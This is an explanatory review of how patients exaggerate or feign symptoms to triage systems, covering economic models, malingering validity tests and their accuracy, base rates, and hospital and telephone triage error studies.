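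If patients want to be rated *b* more urgent than they are, the line between "mild" and "serious" falls at 1/2 − 2*b*. When this bias is 0.25 or more, the nurse learns nothing from what patients say. A third level is possible only when the bias is below about 0.083, so with a bias of 0.1 the nurse would learn no more from a pain scale of 0 to 10 than from a choice of "mild" or "serious". Crawford and Sobel found that, in general, talk can convey more when the two sides want more similar things.

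The result depends on patients not wanting unlimited priority. Someone at 0.2 says "mild" because 0.65 is much more priority than they want, perhaps since it would mean a day of tests. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, full honesty is possible when the two sides have the same interests, but talk conveys no information when their interests are directly opposed.

Most people also dislike lying. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats this dislike as a middle case between traditional models in which people can lie without penalty and those in which they can withhold information but cannot lie, like a patient who can refuse a blood test but can't fake the result. Abeler and colleagues combined data from 90 experiments and found that people lie surprisingly little, mainly because they want to be honest and to be seen as honest.

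Patients may care less about appearing honest to software than to a person. A University of Oxford blog post describes a hypothetical case in which a hospital chatbot asks a patient on a surgical waiting list whether their symptoms have worsened. They haven't, but the patient is tempted to say yes, partly because "it's not as if this is a real person". The NHS already uses chatbots to review waiting lists. If many patients feel this way, moving triage from a nurse to a chatbot would increase exaggeration even if the questions stayed the same.

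### Queues and checks

A patient who jumps the queue makes other patients wait longer. Legros, Vidal and Scull (2025) argue in *The crisis in the French healthcare system* that emergency departments stay overcrowded because patients weigh their own wait but not the delay they impose on others. Queueing theory usually addresses this problem by charging for priority. *An optimal mechanism charging for priority in a queue* (2020) studies this approach, noting that customers may overstate how much waiting harms them if simply asked. In a hospital, however, selling priority would favour wealthy patients over sick ones.

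Estrada Rodriguez, Ibrahim and Zhan (2025), in *On Customer (Dis-)Honesty in Unobservable Queues*, modelled a queue in which people can lie about how urgent they are but find lying unpleasant. The best policy was to believe them under some conditions, but under others it was better to move some of the people who admitted to being non-urgent into the priority queue.

This policy reduces what patients gain by lying. Suppose the priority queue takes one hour and the ordinary queue four, so a lie saves three hours. If a quarter of those who tell the truth get priority anyway, and the two waits stay the same, their average wait falls to 3.25 hours and a lie saves only 2.25. Someone who would lie to save three hours but not 2.25 now tells the truth. However, the policy deliberately overtriages some patients, which delays urgent ones, so it is worthwhile only if it prevents enough false claims.

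A hospital can also check some claims. The economist Robert Townsend analysed this in 1979 as "costly state verification", in which one party knows the truth and the other must spend resources to find it out. Checking everything is wasteful, so the parties agree in advance which reports will trigger a check. In triage, the obvious claims to check are those that raise a patient's priority and rest on their word alone. If checks took ten minutes each, checking all 342 flagged patients in the example would take 57 hours of staff time.

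Checking fewer claims deters lying only if getting caught has a cost. By one Cape Town doctor's estimates, moving from green to orange might save a patient 12 hours. If staff check a share *q* of claims, always detect a lie, and make a caught patient wait *F* extra hours, lying stops paying when

q × F > (1 − q) × 12

Staff would have to check just over half of such claims if the penalty were 12 extra hours, and more than three-quarters if it were 4. If a caught patient only goes back to the green queue, patients still gain on average by lying even when staff check 99% of claims. In the Western Cape, doctors generally treated such patients anyway, so lying kept its full benefit.

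*Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) studies how to combine checks with penalties when people misreport to obtain benefits or credit. Penalties are harder to justify in medicine because real checks are sometimes wrong, and a patient wrongly accused of inventing chest pain could die if the penalty is a longer wait. Eliminating lies may also be the wrong goal. *Priority queueing systems with deceptive customers*, a University of Luxembourg seminar abstract that uses patients as its example, reports a model in which some dishonesty can remain under the best policy even when checks cost nothing.

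### When patients learn what a model rewards

A statistical model trained on past patients works well only while new patients resemble them. Suppose that 200 past patients reported chest pain spreading to the left arm, and 60 of them, or 30%, were having a heart attack. The model learns to give this answer a lot of weight. People find out, and 200 who don't have the symptom start reporting it too. Now only 60 of the 400 people who report it, or 15%, are having a heart attack, although nothing about heart attacks has changed.

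Researchers use the term "performative prediction" for cases where using a model changes the data it was meant to predict. According to the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), model settings that were best for the original data are most likely no longer best for the data that arrive once people respond to those settings.

The natural response is to retrain the model. It would then give arm pain less weight, which would lower the priority of the 60 people having heart attacks. Falsely claiming arm pain would also help less, and dishonest patients might switch to another symptom. *Performative Prediction* (2020) argues that such retraining, though people see it as a game of cat and mouse, can settle at a stable point, where retraining no longer changes the model. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) explains that the standard guarantees of this require the data to respond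 only weakly to changes in the model. That condition may not hold for a symptom that everyone can claim after reading one online post.

A stable model is also not necessarily a good one. It is the best model for the data it leads to, but a different model might lead to better data. Retraining could settle on a triage model that gives chest pain little weight because so many people claim to have it.

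Using the model can change patients' outcomes as well as their answers. If the model gets heart patients treated sooner, fewer of them will need intensive care, and a model retrained on these outcomes may wrongly classify their symptoms as harmless.

### Do patients behave like this?

In these models, people usually know the rule. Patients rarely do at first, but Hardt and colleagues warn that rules are hard to keep secret because they leak and outsiders can infer them from the decisions. Milli and colleagues note that people learn gradually and share what they learn, as romance novelists did about Amazon's recommendations in private chat groups. The Western Cape patients who had discovered the value of reporting chest pain presumably learned in a similar way. An online questionnaire makes the rule even easier to learn, since a user can try it repeatedly with different answers.

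Many patients have no reason to mislead a triage tool, because they want to know whether they are ill. *Patient Choice in Acute Care* (2017) models patients who choose between an emergency department and an urgent care centre in their own interest, but who honestly misjudge how ill they are. Ding, Freeman and Hasija, in *Investigating the Impact of Virtual Triage Technology Adoption*, similarly treat AI triage as advice for people who are bad at assessing themselves. Lying to a tool that only gives advice would just make the advice worse. Patients have an incentive to lie when their answers also decide who gets an appointment.

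Lying can also have drawbacks for the patient. The man who reports chest pain instead of his back pain gets an electrocardiogram, possibly followed by hours of blood tests, while nobody examines his back. He could avoid most of this by exaggerating his back pain instead. The models therefore suggest that exaggeration should be more common than fabrication, although patients who care only about reaching a doctor may accept the tests.

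*Managing Excess Demand for Primary Care* (Abraham, Krčál and Stäbler, 2026) provides the most direct test of whether a dislike of lying restrains patients. In its first experiment, 1,696 UK adults played for money in groups of four. Each player had an even chance of being "high-harm", which meant losing £2.50 unless they claimed from a pool that could serve only three people. Each also received a private signal of their type, which was correct two-thirds of the time.

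Among players with a no-harm signal, 47% chose to claim if everyone else in their group did. Only 26% did so when claiming required them to report that they were high-harm. A 50p fee cut the share to 30%, but it also discouraged some players with a high-harm signal. The false report was a fairly mild lie, because a player with a no-harm signal still had a one-in-three chance of being high-harm.

The effect disappeared when the subject was health. In the second experiment, 1,200 other adults read about four mild complaints and one possible heart problem. One group was told they could phone for a GP appointment. The other was told that only patients who reported severe symptoms on an online form would get one, and that they were free to exaggerate. For the mild complaints, having to lie put off almost nobody. The second group rated their likelihood of exaggerating about as high as the first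 group rated their likelihood of phoning, and both averages were under 20%.

These were statements about imaginary illnesses, and telling people they are free to exaggerate may make exaggeration seem acceptable. Even so, the contrast is a reason not to rely on laboratory games about money to predict how honest patients will be. More information about the symptoms did help. It reduced the stated likelihood of seeking an appointment for mild complaints by three to four percentage points, and raised it from 59% to 76% for the possible heart problem. Abraham and colleagues therefore suggest keeping AI symptom advice separate from the system that books appointments.

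Some players in their money game also behaved in ways the theory does not predict. When claiming required a report of high harm and everyone else was claiming, 31% of players with a high-harm signal reported no harm, giving up an average of £1.25 each. Abraham and colleagues suggest that some may have cared more about the person they would displace than about themselves. Patients who avoid calling an ambulance because they don't want to waste anyone's time may also be putting others first, and a rule that demands more emphatic answers would make them even easier to miss.

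## Research on detecting feigned symptoms

Triage can rely more on what patients say if someone can tell feigned symptoms from real ones. Psychologists have studied how to do this for decades, mostly for courts, insurers and disability agencies. They use "feigning" for both fabrication and gross exaggeration. Their tests work reasonably well in those settings, but emergency departments see different patients, with different motives, and have much less time to assess them.

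### Doctors and actors

To study the quality of care, researchers sometimes send doctors healthy people who act out a scripted illness, without telling the doctors which patients are acting. *Are there valid proxy measures of clinical behaviour?*, a systematic review, found three reports of how often clinicians detected these actors, and the rate was about 3%. In *Comparing the Quality of Direct-to-Consumer Telemedicine*, ten students with no medical training consulted Chinese doctors online in 2022, complaining of hives or describing a child with diarrhoea, and none of the doctors voiced suspicion.

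Some doctors may have had doubts and kept quiet. They also had no reason to look for deception, and the actors were much better prepared than most patients would be. The Chinese students trained for a week. *Using Unannounced Standardized Patients to Assess the Quality of Tuberculosis Care*, a study in Pakistan, recruited ordinary members of the public rather than professional actors, but their training sessions ran over two months. A patient who makes up a story in the waiting room would presumably get caught more often than 3% of the time. Still, these studies suggest that doctors rarely detect deception when the patient's story is consistent.

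The same method works by telephone. In *Quality of clinical aspects of call handling*, trained lay people rang Dutch out-of-hours centres from home and presented scripted problems to the triage staff, with answers ready for every question the staff needed to ask to judge urgency. The study used these calls to measure the quality of triage, which makes sense only if staff generally mistake a well-prepared false caller for a real one.

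Clinicians who are looking for feigning may not do much better. The *American Academy of Clinical Neuropsychology (AACN) 2021 consensus statement on validity assessment* (2021), which 20 specialists approved unanimously, reviews a long line of research and concludes that clinicians' unaided impressions of whether a person is reporting symptoms credibly are unreliable, and sometimes no better than chance. The suspicions that staff recorded in the American psychiatric emergency department are therefore weak evidence of how many patients there were feigning.

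### What validity tests look for

Validity tests are designed to show whether reported symptoms or poor test performance are credible. Symptom validity tests assess what people say about themselves, usually in a questionnaire or a structured interview. Performance validity tests use tasks, such as remembering words, to look for results that are too poor to reflect a person's real ability. Some performance tests stand alone, while others are extra scores that psychologists calculate from ordinary tests of memory or attention.

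Psychologists used to call the second family "effort tests", but the consensus statement discourages the term because a person who deliberately fails a test may be trying hard to do so.

Many tests for feigned symptoms include questions about complaints that real patients rarely have, or rarely have in that combination or to that degree. A single unusual answer is weak evidence of feigning, but many are difficult to explain by illness.

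Performance tests can help detect feigned symptoms by comparing a person's score with what guessing would produce. Suppose a memory test has 20 questions with two possible answers each. Someone who remembers nothing and guesses will get about 10 right. The probability of getting 4 or fewer right by guessing is about 0.6%, so a person who scores that badly has probably recognised the right answers and avoided them. *Effort, symptom validity testing, performance validity testing and traumatic brain injury* (Bigler, 2014) treats a score significantly below chance as the essential sign of malingering on such tests. Most results are less clear, and Bigler warns that scores below a test's cutoff but well above chance are much harder to interpret.

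Psychologists also look for inconsistency, for example between a person's test results and their daily life, or between how they behave when they know someone is watching and when they don't. The Western Cape doctors were using this principle when they noticed patients getting out of wheelchairs after triage. An exception is functional neurological disorder, in which people have real symptoms, such as weakness or seizures, that do not match the physical findings. Svete, Tindell and colleagues point out in *A Retrospective Analysis of Rates of Malingering in a Forensic Psychiatry Practice* that this mismatch is a core feature of the condition, and that these patients are not misrepresenting anything.

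### How researchers test the tests

To measure how accurately a test detects feigned symptoms, researchers need to know who is feigning. One way to ensure this is to ask volunteers to feign. Puente-López, Pina and colleagues (2022), in *The Impact of Different Forms of Coaching on the Structured Inventory*, did this with students at a Spanish university, who imagined that a traffic accident had left them anxious and depressed, that they had largely recovered, and that they had decided to pretend they hadn't, to get compensation. The comparison group was 58 patients who genuinely had such symptoms after an accident and had already settled their claims.

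In this design the researchers know who is feigning, but not whether the volunteers feign like people with something at stake. These students could earn an extra point on a course grade, and they were about 20 years younger than the patients. If volunteers overact, a test will look more sensitive than it is. A test that separates healthy people who are feigning from healthy people who are honest may also flag people who are really sick. According to the consensus statement, comparing only healthy groups is of questionable use once a test is past its early development.

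Researchers can instead study people who have real incentives to feign and classify them by other evidence, which psychologists call a known-groups design. They might compare people who are suing over a mild head injury and have failed several validity tests with people who have severe brain injuries and no legal claim. A mild injury should not cause lasting impairment, so if the first group does worse on a new test, feigning is a likely reason.

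The weakness is that the groups are only as accurate as the evidence used to form them. Skilled feigners who pass all the existing tests are classed as honest or left out of the study, so the study may not measure whether the new test detects them. Honest patients can also be left out. If 15 of 100 honest patients fail a new test because they are too impaired to do it, its specificity is 85%. But if the researchers had excluded 10 of those 15 for also failing older tests, only 5 of the remaining 90 would fail, and the specificity would appear to be 94%.

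### How accurate are they?

The Test of Memory Malingering is among the best-studied performance tests. Martin, Schroeder and colleagues pooled 60 articles in *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the Test of Memory Malingering* (2019). Other tests assess reported symptoms. *A Meta-Analysis of the Miller Forensic Assessment of Symptoms Test (M-FAST)* (2019) combined 12 research reports on a brief screening test. In *The Structured Inventory of Malingered Symptomatology (SIMS)* (2014), van Impelen, Merckelbach and colleagues reviewed a 75-item true-or-false questionnaire.

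| Test | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Test of Memory Malingering, traditional cutoffs | 46–56% | 96–98% |
| Test of Memory Malingering, modified cutoff | 59–70% | 91–97% |
| M-FAST | 83% | 85% |
| SIMS, mainly volunteers and forensic cases | 87–100% | 60–93% |
| SIMS, clinical patients | – | 37–59% |

The memory test misses about half of feigners at its traditional cutoffs, which were chosen to limit false alarms. Psychologists generally accept a false alarm rate of no more than 10%, because a wrong accusation can make someone lose credibility or income. Passing such a test is therefore only modest evidence of honesty.

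The last row implies that between 41% and 63% of ordinary patients failed the SIMS, but the researchers behind those figures simply assumed that these patients were honest. Puente-López, Pina and colleagues (2025) no longer accept that assumption in *Prevalence of Symptom Overreporting in the Structured Inventory of Malingered Symptomatology (SIMS)*. They combined results for 8,844 patients whom clinicians had assessed outside any legal case, and found that 36% scored above a somewhat stricter cutoff. Some of these people may have been exaggerating, and others may have filled in the form carelessly or had unusual but real symptoms. Most of the studies did not report whether they had excluded patients with something to gain. The rates varied so much between studies that a new one could plausibly find anything from 9% to 76%.

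Some honest people are especially likely to fail these tests. Martin and colleagues found that the memory test's specificity fell well below acceptable levels in people with dementia. The consensus statement also lists people with severe brain injuries after a long coma and some people with schizophrenia. It reports that among patients with early Alzheimer's disease, false alarm rates were 13% on one performance measure and 70% on another, but only 5% of patients failed both.

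### Combining several tests

That last result shows why psychologists seldom rely on a single test. In one study that the consensus statement cites, about 40% of credible patients at a neuropsychology clinic failed one validity test, though none had a motive to feign. In another study, of patients who did have a motive, 57% of single failures probably reflected invalid performance.

Giving more tests creates more chances for an honest person to fail one. If each of seven tests has a 10% false alarm rate and the errors are independent, the probability that an honest person fails at least one is

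1 − 0.9⁷ = 52%

The probability of failing two or more tests is about 15%. Real patients seem to do better than such calculations suggest. Computer simulations have overestimated false alarms compared with clinical data, apparently because honest patients' scores are heavily skewed, with most of these patients passing comfortably.

The 20 specialists therefore support a threshold of two or more failed tests when a psychologist gives no more than about seven to nine. They did not agree on a rule for longer batteries, for which there are too few data. They insist that a count of failed tests cannot establish malingering. To establish it, a clinician needs evidence of an outside incentive, must rule out other explanations, and should weigh the person's history, records and behaviour. Someone who passes every test may still be malingering.

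### Coaching by people and by chatbots

Validity tests are effective only if test-takers do not know how they work. Psychologists therefore try to keep the materials and scoring methods from outsiders, with mixed success. Lawyers in brain injury cases routinely coach their clients on how to approach the tests, according to *The effect of coaching on the simulated malingering of memory impairment* (Rüsseler, Brett and colleagues, 2008).

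The Spanish experiment compared several kinds of preparation. Knowing the symptoms of anxiety and depression did little to help volunteers avoid detection by the SIMS. Volunteers who learned about validity tests did better, although their average score was still above the cutoff. They also reported less depression and anxiety than the genuine patients did, which weakened their claims.

A chatbot could coach anyone to feign symptoms, privately and at almost no cost. No published experiment appears to have tested whether such coaching works, so the closest evidence comes from studies of coaching by people. If those results apply to chatbots, one that only lists the symptoms of an illness would not help a patient much on a validity test. But triage staff don't use validity tests, and a list of symptoms may be enough to get past a triage questionnaire.

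*The Average Patient* (2026) had 17 language models play patients and compared their questionnaire answers with those of real people. One comparison drew on a study in which university students filled in a questionnaire about symptoms after trauma. Of these students, 69 had been injured. Another 39 were uninjured, but researchers had told them that an injury would earn them a tuition discount and that nobody would ever find out.

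A simple statistical classifier could distinguish 16 of the 17 models from the genuinely injured students. It could not distinguish the human feigners from the injured students, scoring 0.51 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. However, each comparison included only 14 to 24 genuine patients, so a larger study might have found a difference. The models were detectable because their simulated patients were too typical. Across a range of questionnaires, real people with the same total score differed from one another 1.5 to 11 times as much as a model's simulated patients did.

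Software might therefore be able to recognise symptom questionnaires that a chatbot has filled in by itself, although the models in this study, which included GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are no longer the strongest. Answers from a person who takes a chatbot's advice and then responds in their own way would be harder to recognise. The result also matters for training lie detectors on artificial data. *Honesty-Aware Multi-Agent Framework for High-Fidelity Synthetic Data Generation in Digital Psychiatric Intake* (2026) proposes a way to generate dialogues between doctors and psychiatric patients. A detector trained on such dialogues would learn only from lies that models invent, which may be less varied than the lies people tell.

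### The dispute over base rates

Experts disagree sharply about what share of people who take these tests are feigning. In 2009, the neuropsychologist Glenn Larrabee and two colleagues proposed a rate of 40%, plus or minus 10 percentage points, among people seeking compensation.

*Base Rates of Malingering and Symptom Exaggeration* (Mittenberg, Patton and colleagues, 2002) surveyed board-certified neuropsychologists in the United States, whose caseloads totaled 33,531 cases a year. The respondents thought malingering or exaggeration was probable in 39% of mild head injury claims, about 30% of personal injury and disability cases, and 8% of medical cases. An earlier review by Larrabee covered 11 studies of mild head injury, in which an average of 40% of people did suspiciously badly on tests, with individual studies ranging from 15% to 64%.

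The psychologist Gerald Young reviewed these sources in 2015 and argued for a much lower figure, 15% plus or minus 15 percentage points. He objected that the survey had not defined malingering or separated it from exaggeration, and that some later studies counted anyone who failed a single test. Others added "probable" malingerers to "definite" ones. In a study of 508 people seeking compensation for chronic pain, up to 36% were probable or definite malingerers, but only 10% were definite. In Larrabee's sample of 95 people, the figures were 43% and 25%.

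Much of the disagreement about how common malingering is concerns which cases to count. The strongest evidence for definite malingering is a score below chance, which a careful feigner can avoid, so counting only definite cases must miss some people. Counting probable cases includes more of them, but also includes honest people who failed a couple of tests for other reasons. The evidence does not show where the true figure lies between these two counts.

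Newer data have not resolved the matter. Svete and colleagues studied 1,300 people assessed at a Kentucky forensic psychiatry practice, mostly for work injuries and head injuries, and found that 24% failed at least three validity scales. But the 12 scales came from only four tests, so a person could fail three on one questionnaire. People referred by their own lawyers were about half as likely to fail as those referred by the opposing side, which suggests that the failure rate even within one clinic depends on who refers the cases.

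An emergency department can't use the 40% or 15% figure to estimate how many of its patients are feigning, because the people in these studies were mostly claiming money for a lasting disability. Emergency patients mostly want treatment, and many arrive too ill or frightened to plan anything. Those who do feign may want a shorter wait, a bed or a prescription.

*Performance Validity Test Failure in the Clinical Population* collects studies showing that failure rates differ considerably even among hospital patients. In one group of 615 patients with various conditions, about 8% failed the Test of Memory Malingering. The rate was 15% in another group, in which about two-thirds of patients had a known or suspected outside incentive. A quarter of 80 patients with mild brain injuries failed a different test, and most of them were receiving or seeking compensation. These hospitals differed in other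 ways too, but the pattern fits the idea that people feign more when they have more to gain.

Surveys of the general public are no better as a guide to triage. In *Prevalence Estimates of Symptom Feigning and Malingering in Spain* (Puente-López, Pina and colleagues, 2022), about a third of the 1,003 participants said they had feigned symptoms, and headaches were among the most common. Someone who feigned a migraine to get a day off work may never have lied to a triage nurse.

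### What a failed test means

Suppose 1,000 people take a validity test with 60% sensitivity and 90% specificity, which is fairly typical of performance tests. The table shows the results for three base rates. The lowest, 5%, is close to the estimates that *Detecting Malingered COVID-19 Symptoms Using the Verifiability Approach* cites for ordinary clinical samples. The other two are Young's and Larrabee's central figures.

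| Base rate of feigning | Feigning, flagged | Feigning, missed | Honest, flagged | Total flagged | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 30 | 20 | 95 | 125 | 24% |
| 15% | 90 | 60 | 85 | 175 | 51% |
| 40% | 240 | 160 | 60 | 300 | 80% |

If Larrabee's estimate of the base rate is right, four out of five flags in a compensation clinic are correct. With a base rate of 5%, about three out of four flags are wrong, since 95 of the 125 people flagged are honest.

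Feigners are flagged 60% of the time and honest people 10% of the time, so a flag multiplies the odds that someone is feigning by six. At a base rate of 5%, the odds rise from 1:19 to 6:19, which is a probability of 24%. At a base rate of 40%, they rise from 2:3 to 12:3, which is 80%.

The consensus statement makes the same calculation with average accuracies from two meta-analyses of performance tests. One found a sensitivity of 56% and a specificity of 95%, and the other found 69% and 90%. At a base rate of 40%, the probability that a failed test is a true positive is 88% using the first pair of figures and 82% using the second. At a base rate of 5%, these probabilities would fall to about 37% and 27%.

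Requiring patients to fail two tests makes a flag more reliable but lets more feigners through. If the second test had the same accuracy and its errors were independent of the first's, about 18 feigners and 10 honest people would be flagged at the 5% base rate. Nearly two-thirds of the flags would be correct, but 32 of the 50 feigners would go undetected. Assuming independence is optimistic, because a confused or exhausted patient may fail both tests for the same reason.

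Passing a test is also informative. At the 5% base rate, about 98% of the people who pass the single test (855 of 875) are honest. Clinicians may give a pass too little weight. In *Experts’ Failure to Consider the Negative Predictive Power of Symptom Validity Tests*, Niesten, Merckelbach and colleagues (2022) gave students and clinical experts a case description that hinted at the stereotype of the antisocial patient who feigns. Normal test results should have eased their suspicion, but the experts failed to take them into account, as the paper's title indicates. A triage nurse who already distrusts a patient might likewise disregard a reassuring result from software.

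### From the clinic to the triage desk

A failed validity test does not show that a patient is well. The consensus statement stresses that people can exaggerate or even malinger while having a genuine disorder, and Svete and colleagues say the same. A man who calls his back pain unbearable when it is moderate may still have a spinal infection. In a compensation case, an assessor can declare his account unreliable and leave open whether he is ill. A triage nurse still has to assign him a colour for urgency, and if his account is unreliable, she needs more measurements and a closer examination before she can safely rate him as low urgency.

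Time is another obstacle. At five seconds per item, the 75-item SIMS would take more than six minutes, over half the ten-minute target for an orange patient on the South African scale. A forensic assessment adds an interview, several more tests and a review of old records. Someone who is short of breath or has a suspected stroke should not sit through any of this, and impaired thinking could make them fail the tests.

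The content of the tests is also poorly suited to triage. Symptom tests detect implausible complaints, but people who want to move up the queue tend to choose common and serious ones, such as chest pain. Performance tests have no obvious equivalent at the triage desk, because nobody measures memory there. Validity tests also depend on secrecy, which would be hard to maintain when patients can easily learn triage rules.

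Parts of the research could still help designers of AI triage. Software can quickly check for inconsistencies between answers, records and measurements, and the research on combining tests suggests waiting for several independent signs before doubting a patient. A developer adding a credibility score should test it on seriously ill people, including those with dementia or confusion, because testing it on healthy volunteers would make it look safer than it is. The developer would also need to estimate how common feigning is in the departments that will use the score, and report how many honest patients it flags for each feigner it catches.

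How staff respond to a flag matters as much as its accuracy. Suppose a department where 5% of patients feign symptoms lowers the priority of all 125 people whom the test flags. If one in ten of the 95 honest patients needs urgent care, nine or ten urgent patients wait longer so that 30 feigners lose their advantage. Some of those 30 may also be ill. If staff instead ask an extra question or do a quick examination, a false alarm takes up a few minutes.

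## What patient records show about triage errors and their harm

Triage errors are common even when nobody is trying to deceive. Hospital records cover millions of visits, so they are the best evidence of how often these errors happen and how much they harm patients. Developers also use the records to build and test AI triage. But the records rarely show whether a patient meant to mislead, so errors caused by deception look the same as ordinary ones.

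### Five million visits in California

The largest study of this kind covers 5,315,176 adult visits between 2016 and 2020 to 21 emergency departments that the health-care provider Kaiser Permanente runs in northern California. Nurses there used the Emergency Severity Index, the most common triage scale in the United States, which runs from level 1 (most urgent) to level 5. They assign levels 1 and 2 to patients in danger and sort the rest by how many types of resource they expect each to use. Blood tests, an electrocardiogram, an X-ray and a drip each count as one type, but tablets, splints and simple wound care do not count.

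*Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2023) identified triage errors by comparing each patient's triage level with the care that followed. A panel of five emergency doctors and three nurses defined the errors and listed the treatments that indicate serious illness.

| Level at triage | Undertriage if the patient | Overtriage if the patient |
|---|---|---|
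| 1 | – | used fewer than two types of resource and needed no critical treatment |
| 2 | needed lifesaving treatment within an hour | used fewer than two types of resource |
| 3 | needed lifesaving or other critical treatment at any time | used fewer than two types of resource |
| 4 | used two or more types of resource, went into hospital, or needed any listed treatment | used no resources |
| 5 | used any resource, went into hospital, or needed any listed treatment | – |

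By these definitions, nurses undertriaged 3.3% of patients and overtriaged 28.9%. Many of the errors were small. For example, a level 3 patient who had only a blood test counts as overtriaged, because the nurse should have expected one type of resource, not two. Sax and colleagues therefore also counted the errors most likely to matter, such as assigning level 2 or 3 to patients who used no resources before going home. By that count, nurses undertriaged 1.1% of patients and overtriaged 7.0%.

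Undertriage can be a serious problem even when its overall rate is low, because few patients are critically ill. Nurses put about a third of the patients who needed critical treatment in levels 3 to 5. These included some patients at level 4 with strokes that called for clot-dissolving drugs, and some at level 3 in septic shock, a collapse of the circulation caused by infection.

Not all of these were mistakes that a nurse could have avoided. The definitions rely on hindsight, and some patients get worse after triage. For example, about half of the level 3 patients who counted as undertriaged because they received a critical drug had been given concentrated glucose, which treats low blood sugar. Many of them took insulin or similar medicines, and their blood sugar may have been normal when they arrived and fallen while they waited.

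After adjusting for other differences, Sax and colleagues also found that Black patients were 18% more likely than white patients to be undertriaged and 5% more likely to be overtriaged. The records do not show why. The gap in undertriage could widen if nurses became more sceptical of what patients tell them.

Overtriage fell from 31% of visits in 2016 to 29% in 2019. If many patients had been learning what to say to game triage, it should have risen. The fall is weak evidence against such gaming, since nurses may have become more accurate over the same period.

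### Errors over the telephone

Call-takers have only the caller's words to go on, and these are often a poor guide. Deakin, Sherwood and colleagues (2006), in *Does telephone triage of emergency (999) calls using advanced medical priority dispatch*, checked 42,657 emergency calls from the Southampton area of England against hospital diagnoses. The ambulance service had sorted the calls with a computerised question system. Only about one in 18 patients with chest pain had an acute coronary syndrome, meaning a heart attack or a sudden loss of blood supply that threatens to cause one.

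The Western Cape doctors had heard patients use chest pain, among other complaints, to jump the queue. But 17 of 18 patients with chest pain had something else, and they need not have been lying, because strained muscles, indigestion and panic can all cause real chest pain. The opposite error was also common. Of the 263 patients who did have the syndrome, 76 had no chest pain, and the system classed 33 as not in life-threatening danger.

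Callers can also describe a dying patient in words that sound mild. Between 2018 and 2023, dispatchers at the emergency call centre in Bologna, Italy, gave low or moderate priority to 382 patients with breathing problems whom ambulance crews then found critically ill or in cardiac arrest. Two senior dispatchers listened to the recordings and, in 112 of them, heard vivid everyday descriptions that might have revealed the danger, most often the word "phlegm". To a dispatcher, phlegm suggests a chest infection, but callers may use the word for the gurgling of a blocked airway.

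These callers had rung for an ambulance and were describing what they heard, so there is little reason to think they were minimising. Asking the caller to hold the phone near the patient could have helped, but dispatchers listened to the patient's breathing in only 14 of the 382 calls. Nobody reviewed a matching set of correctly triaged calls, so it is unclear how often callers who say "phlegm" are describing nothing more serious.

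Estimates of how often telephone triage goes wrong vary widely. Churruca, Ellis and colleagues (2023), in *The place of digital triage in a complex healthcare system*, cite a systematic review in which the typical service gave appropriate advice in 75% of calls. The share of callers directed to too low a level of care ranged from 0.2% to 50%. Some of this variation must come from differences in how researchers define an error, so it is hard to use any single figure as a baseline for detecting gaming.

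### Honest patients misjudge their own urgency

*A Comparison Between Computer-Assisted Self-Triage by Patients and Triage Performed by Nurses* (Trivedi, Littmann and colleagues, 2021) tested whether patients at a hospital in Saskatoon, Canada, could triage themselves. The 492 participants, who had come without an ambulance, answered a few yes-or-no questions on a tablet and predicted whether they would need to stay in hospital. A triage nurse then assessed them as usual, without seeing the answers.

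Patients could predict to some extent whether they would be admitted. The hospital admitted 27% of those who expected to stay and 11% of those who did not. Predictions were more useful for heart and lung complaints, where the hospital admitted 47% of those who expected to stay. But the triage level based on patients' answers was more urgent than the nurse's for 65% of them, and less urgent for only 8%. Thirty per cent said their condition threatened life or limb, while the nurses put nobody in the most urgent category.

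These patients gained nothing by exaggerating on the tablet, because the nurse did not see the result. Some may have exaggerated anyway because they did not understand this or wanted their answers to match what they were about to tell the nurse. Most of the gap probably comes from worry, a lack of medical knowledge and a crude questionnaire. Trivedi and colleagues still expect that patients anywhere would manipulate a self-assessment score out of self-interest. Their study could not test this, but it shows how much overtriage to expect when patients have little reason to manipulate the score.

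A larger study in Turkey had similar results. In *Agreement and Classification Performance of a Mobile Self-Triage Application*, Önler, Serin and Caglar (2026) gave a tablet questionnaire to 2,274 walk-in patients with stable vital signs. Clinicians then triaged the patients without seeing the application's results, which did not affect anyone's care. The application overtriaged 51% of patients and undertriaged 6%. It identified 94% of the patients whom clinicians considered urgent, but only 29% of those they considered non-urgent.

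One design choice shows how software can cause overtriage by itself. Patients who had certain kinds of pain and reported no other warning signs rated their pain on a slider from 0 to 10. A score of 5 to 7 made them urgent, and 8 or more made them very urgent. The slider started at 5, so a patient who confirmed it without moving it became urgent. Overtriage exceeded 70% for headache and low back pain. Some patients with back pain had merely accepted the default, but an analyst who saw only the results might suspect them of exaggerating.

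People often misjudge urgency, even when paid for accuracy. In *The Triage Capability of Laypersons*, Kopka, Feufel and colleagues (2022) analysed an online test in which 91 US adults without medical training read 45 short patient descriptions and chose a level of care for each. Participants earned a $3 bonus if they got more than 58% right. On average, they missed about a third of the emergencies and recommended professional care in more than half of the cases that could have been treated at home. They felt certain about 79% of their wrong answers. A patient who insists that a minor problem is serious may therefore be honestly mistaken.

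### How undertriage harms patients

Undertriage is most harmful when it delays urgent treatment. In *Emergency Department Triage Accuracy and Delays in Care for High-Risk Conditions*, Sax, Warton and colleagues (2025) studied 5,929 patients at the same Californian hospitals who had one of three dangerous conditions: bleeding around the brain, a tear in the wall of the aorta (the body's main artery), or a severe type of heart attack that an electrocardiogram can identify.

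Undertriaged patients with bleeding around the brain waited 33 minutes longer for a doctor to order blood-pressure drugs, but only about two minutes longer for a brain scan order. Those with a torn aorta waited nine minutes longer for a scan order and 18 minutes longer for a drug order, and spent 64 more minutes in the department before leaving for further treatment. Sax and colleagues did not measure deaths, but an extra hour is clearly dangerous. They cite estimates that a tear in the part of the aorta near the heart kills 0.5% to 2% of patients for each hour after symptoms begin.

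Undertriage made almost no difference to the heart attack patients. Nurses in these hospitals must perform a rapid electrocardiogram when they suspect a heart attack, and doctors or nurses typically ordered one within five minutes regardless of triage level. A quick objective test can therefore protect a patient ranked too low, even when the nurse doubts the patient's story.

The rule works only if something prompts the test. About 79% of the heart attack patients complained of chest pain, so the rule had an obvious trigger. Fewer than half of the patients with a torn aorta reported chest pain, and fewer than half of those with bleeding around the brain reported a headache. A patient who hides chest pain because he wants to go home could also fail to trigger the rule.

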